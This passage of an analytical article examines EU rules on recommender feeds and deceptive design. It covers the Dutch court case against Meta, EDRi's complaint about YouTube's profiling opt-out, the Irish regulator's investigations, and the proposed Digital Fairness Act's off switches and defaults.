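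The appeal court raised the maximum penalty from €5 million to €10 million. At €100,000 a day, Meta would have reached the old maximum after 50 days and would reach the new one after 100, after which the order imposes no further penalty for delay. The judges considered the old maximum too weak an incentive given Meta's finances and how soon Meta would reach it. Bits of Freedom had asked for €100 million, which would have kept the daily penalty running for 1,000 days.

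Bits of Freedom announced on 21 May that Meta had appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court, which checks whether the lower courts applied the law correctly and does not reassess the facts. In July, while the appeal was pending, Fabbri expected a ruling for Bits of Freedom to influence how other EU countries interpret Articles 27 and 38. A ruling for Meta could let it restore the old feed in the Netherlands.

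### The arrow and the missing functions

Bits of Freedom also lost some of its arguments. It objected that Instagram's iPhone app marked the switch to a non-profiling feed with only a small "v" beside the words "For You", and that users would not realise they could press it. The same symbol led to the alternative order for comments.

The appeal court disagreed. It accepted Meta's explanation that the "v" was a downward arrow opening further options, and found it plausible that people commonly recognise the symbol as a drop-down menu. Meta could have used a clearer sign, but the court did not think the law required one.

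The judges' view is reasonable, but a user test could answer the question better. Someone may recognise a drop-down arrow and still not expect to find a feed without profiling behind it. Researchers could ask Instagram users to switch to a chronological feed and count how many press the arrow without help. The judgment mentions no such test by either side, and the court gave only a provisional view.

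The complaint about missing functions failed on procedural grounds because Bits of Freedom had described the problem in the October case without attaching a specific claim to it, and did not correct this on appeal. The court therefore did not decide whether a platform may make its non-profiling feed less useful in other ways. That question matters because an easily accessible switch achieves little if people quickly abandon the feed it leads to. EDRi raised the same problem in its complaint about YouTube.

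### The way out of profiling on YouTube

In March 2026 EDRi complained to Belgium's telecommunications regulator that YouTube had hidden its option for recommendations without profiling inside the history settings. The complaint, *Complaint Against Google Ireland Ltd* (2026), draws on a February inspection of YouTube's website and mobile apps. EDRi found that users can opt out of profiling only by turning off YouTube History.

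| Task | Minimum effort, by EDRi's count | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|
| Leave profiling on the website | 5 steps | Nothing about a non-profiling feed, and a warning about losing personalised features |
| Leave profiling in the Android app | 7 steps | Much the same |
| Return to profiling | 2 clicks | A permanent prompt on the home page |

On YouTube's website, turning history off takes two and a half times as many actions as turning it back on, and on Android it takes three and a half times as many. Poor organisation alone is unlikely to explain this difference, since YouTube puts the option to turn history back on in the middle of the home page.

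The counts also apply only to a user who already knows where to go. Someone looking for a feed without profiling could open every menu and never find those words. According to EDRi, YouTube's screens don't mention that turning off history changes the type of recommender, or that an alternative exists. New users can decline to save their history when they create an account, but YouTube doesn't explain there either that this choice affects recommendations.

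After the user completes these steps, the home page is blank apart from a prompt to turn history back on. Recommendations still appear beside a video once the user plays one, and EDRi presumes that these don't use profiling. It argues that the empty home page breaches Article 38, which requires an alternative for each recommender system. If the home page has its own recommender, removing its recommendations isn't the same as offering different ones. EDRi suggests filling the page with popular videos or the most-watched videos of the past hour, day or week.

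These are a complainant's findings, and the counts are ambiguous. EDRi refers to five or seven "steps" in one passage and to the same number of "levels of submenus" in another, but confirming a choice on a warning screen is a step without being a menu level. A regulator would need to repeat the count using the screenshots in the complaint's annex.

EDRi also says users lose all their viewing data, but elsewhere it criticises YouTube for only ever "pausing" the history. YouTube's help pages treat turning history off and deleting it as separate actions, so the existing list probably survives. A user who turns history off would then lose only the record of what she watches afterwards, which is a smaller loss but still an unnecessary one if she likes to find old videos again.

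Google could defend linking viewing history to recommendations by arguing that it has to stop collecting viewing data when someone rejects profiling. The EDPB's advice gives this argument some support, but the advice concerns data that a platform collects to profile people. YouTube could keep a list of watched videos for the user's own reference and exclude it from the recommender. EDRi asks for this separation, along with a choice that persists across devices.

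Google might also object to EDRi's use of Article 25(3), which allows the Commission to issue guidelines on certain practices, including repeatedly asking people to make a choice they have already made. EDRi treats the permanent home page prompt as such a practice. The comparison is reasonable, but Article 25(3) does not itself ban the prompt, so EDRi would still need to show that it materially impairs users' decisions under Article 25(1).

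EDRi cites LinkedIn as a better design, because it put a choice between "Most relevant first" and "Most recent first" at the top of its feed. For YouTube, EDRi proposes a small drop-down box near the search bar. Bits of Freedom criticised a similar design on Instagram, so the campaigners presumably object less to drop-down menus than to an unexplained arrow.

EDRi is more cautious about YouTube's motives than Superbloom was. It argues that a non-profiling feed could reduce viewing and advertising revenue, which "could motivate" Google to discourage people from using it. The legal case doesn't depend on Google's motive, because an impairment "in effect" is enough.

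### Ireland's investigations

A national court's ruling applies only in that country, but a regulator's decision can apply more widely in the EU. Meta has its European headquarters in Ireland, so the Irish media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, supervises it under the DSA alongside the Commission. On 5 May, Coimisiún na Meán announced two formal investigations into the company in *Two investigations commenced into Meta, in respect of Facebook & Instagram* (2026).

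The investigations raise much the same issues as the Dutch case. The regulator will examine whether users can select and change their preferred recommender directly and easily (Article 27(3)), and whether the interfaces deceive users or manipulate them away from a non-profiling feed (Article 25(1)). It can fine a platform up to 6% of its turnover, which could be billions of euros for a company of Meta's size, while the Dutch penalty is capped at €10 million.

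The regulator opened the investigations after its own reviews and an assessment of complaints. It referred to "potential" dark patterns and the "possible" inability of users to change feeds, so the announcement is evidence of official concern rather than of a breach. The regulator gave no date for a decision.

Bits of Freedom, EDRi and two partner organisations filed a complaint with the regulator in April 2025 on behalf of an Irish user of Facebook and Instagram. The investigations began more than a year later. By then, Bits of Freedom had sued and won, and the changes had reached Dutch users. The complainants welcomed the investigations but criticised the regulator for telling them little while they waited.

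The regulatory investigation is slower than the Dutch court case, but it could reveal more about whether the obstacles were deliberate. The DSA lets national regulators demand information from companies, so Irish investigators could ask Meta which versions of the feed switch it tested and why it chose the one it did. The Dutch court had to judge the interface mostly without such information.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would add

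On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed a new consumer law, the *Digital Fairness Act*. It would replace a 2005 directive on unfair commercial practices, which each of the 27 member states had written into its own law, with a single regulation that applies directly. The European Parliament and the member states can still amend the proposal.

Article 10 would prohibit interfaces that are likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. The wording is close to Article 25 of the DSA, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the scope is wider. The DSA's ban covers only online platforms and excludes practices that consumer and data protection law already governs, while Article 10 would cover any business with an online interface.

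*Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) points out that the proposal treats the decision to keep using a service as a commercial decision. Consumer law could therefore apply to a feed that is free to use, and a design that keeps someone scrolling could count as distorting economic behaviour even if she never buys anything.

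The proposal also contains a blacklist of ten deceptive designs that would be illegal in all circumstances, so regulators would not have to show that a listed design had impaired anyone's choice. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) gives examples such as fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision, and deliberately complicated ways of refusing. *Digital Fairness Act* (Stanciuc, 2026) adds false claims of low stock, pre-ticked extras and nagging pop-ups. The Commission could extend the list without a new law.

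Several of these examples concern shopping, but two could apply to feeds. The prompt on YouTube's blank home page might count as a repeated attempt to reverse a decision, although a button that stays in one place is less intrusive than a pop-up. The five or seven steps to opt out of profiling might count as a complicated way of refusing. If the ban covers only "deliberately" complicated designs, as Domínguez de Olazábal's summary suggests, regulators would again have to prove intent. They might then find Article 10's general ban easier to use, because it covers designs that are "likely" to distort behaviour.

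The second addition would require services to let users disable features designed, or reasonably foreseen, to encourage compulsive use, according to Stanciuc. Domínguez de Olazábal explains that Article 17 recognises autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, engagement streaks (counts of consecutive days on which someone has used an app) and some interactions with AI as features that can have this effect. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) notes that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal on children's safety online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

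Personalised recommendations are not among those examples, so it is unclear whether the off switch would cover them, though the general test could be broad enough. Fabbri reports that in its July 2026 preliminary findings against Meta under the DSA, the Commission named "highly personalised recommendations" among the features that feed the urge to keep scrolling. The Commission would find it hard to argue later that nobody could reasonably foresee this effect. But platforms could reply that lawmakers would have named something so central to social media if they had meant to include it.

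If the switch covers only autoplay and endless scrolling, our user could make her feed stop after a few videos, but it would still show her the same war clips. If it covers personalised recommendations, it would largely duplicate Article 38 of the DSA for the largest platforms and extend a similar right to smaller services. Neither version would give her a better way to tell the recommender what she doesn't want.

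Article 29 is meant to keep the off switch from becoming another hidden control. Sibony and colleagues describe it as a ban on any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the proposal's new rules on digital fairness. A company that put the switch seven screens deep would risk breaking both Article 29 and Article 17. In large cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover. The rules would apply 12 months after the law takes effect.

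### Objections to the proposal

Industry groups dispute the need for the new rules. *Upcoming Digital Fairness Act Risks Duplicating Existing EU Rules, New Explainer Warns* (Peters, 2026) sets out the view of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, which wanted the EU to focus on enforcing existing laws. The Dutch case partly supports this view, because Bits of Freedom won under the DSA and Meta changed its apps without new legislation.

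But the case also shows how much effort the present rules require. A campaign group had to persuade a court that the design of each section of each app was unlawful, and the result applied in only one country. Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at EDRi, accepts that existing law often prohibits deceptive designs, but thinks they have spread anyway because regulators need complex legal assessments to establish unfairness. A blacklist would shorten that work for the designs it lists.

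A different objection, from the technology think tank ITIF (2026), is that "addictive design" is a made-up category and that no clinical evidence shows the listed features cause addiction. ITIF also objects that a test based on "compulsive" or "excessive" use could apply to books and television. These are good reasons to avoid medical claims and to define the features precisely. They are weaker arguments against the off switch, because people without a disorder can have good reasons to turn off autoplay.

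### Off switches or protective defaults

The most important disagreement among supporters of regulation is over the default setting. The Commission would leave the features on and let people turn them off, while Domínguez de Olazábal would prefer them off until a user asks for them. In the months before the proposal, EDRi's *Breaking the extractive digital business model* (2026) and the *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026) from the European consumer organisation BEUC both called for fairness "by design and by default".

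The Commission considered turning attention-maximising features off for everyone. According to Domínguez de Olazábal, it rejected the idea in its impact assessment, partly over concerns about disrupting business models and the consumer experience. The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026) reports that Michael McGrath, the consumer protection commissioner, described the proposal's aim as "more choice and control for consumers". An off switch fits that aim because people who like autoplay keep it without doing anything.

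Domínguez de Olazábal replies that people can enjoy a service without wanting a company to keep testing ways to hold their attention. She also cites the Commission's public consultation, in which 58% of the respondents who supported EU action on addictive design favoured letting people opt in to such features. That figure is a poor measure of public opinion, because it leaves out respondents who opposed EU action and because people with strong views are more likely to answer a consultation.

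She mainly argues that an off switch makes individuals responsible for protecting themselves against designs that companies develop, test and profit from. Evidence on defaults supports her concern. If people treat feed settings the way visitors to the German website treated pre-ticked cookie boxes, most will keep autoplay simply because it is on by default.

But a protective default, such as having autoplay off, could also leave many people with a setting they don't want. Suppose, with invented figures, that 300 of 1,000 users would rather have autoplay off and 700 would rather have it on. If 20% of the people who dislike the default find the switch, 240 people are stuck with the wrong setting when autoplay starts on, and 560 when it starts off.

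The comparison changes if the switch is easier to find for people who want to turn autoplay on than for those who want to turn it off. A platform that earns money from viewing has much more reason to help the first group. If 80% of those who wanted autoplay found the switch, the protective default would leave only 140 people with the wrong setting. The two defaults leave equal numbers with the wrong setting when about 66% find it. Counting people also treats every mistake as equally serious, although losing several hours of sleep is much worse than having to press "play".

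Domínguez de Olazábal warns that an off switch could cause the same problems as cookie banners, with confusing settings and constant choices that frustrate users until they blame the law. But EU cookie rules already require consent before most tracking, which is closer to the default she prefers. Banners became a nuisance largely because companies kept asking people to give up that protection. If autoplay were off by default, platforms could similarly prompt people to enable it every time they opened the app.

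A protective default would therefore need a strict limit on prompts to change it. The blacklist's ban on repeated attempts to reverse a user's decision might provide that limit, but only if leaving a default in place counts as a decision. Otherwise, platforms could argue that users who never touched the setting had not made one.

She also raises a legal question about features that are manipulative in themselves. If a design would break the general ban in Article 10, a company shouldn't be able to defend it by saying that users can turn it off. The proposal needs to make clear which rule prevails.

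A protective default would be a much larger change for personalised recommendations than for autoplay. Everyone would start with a feed ordered by date or popularity, which Mosseri says people use less and like less. Platforms could instead set no default and ask each new user to choose between two equally prominent feeds, which would fit the EDPB's advice to present the options equally. Choosing would take a few seconds, provided the platform remembered the answer.
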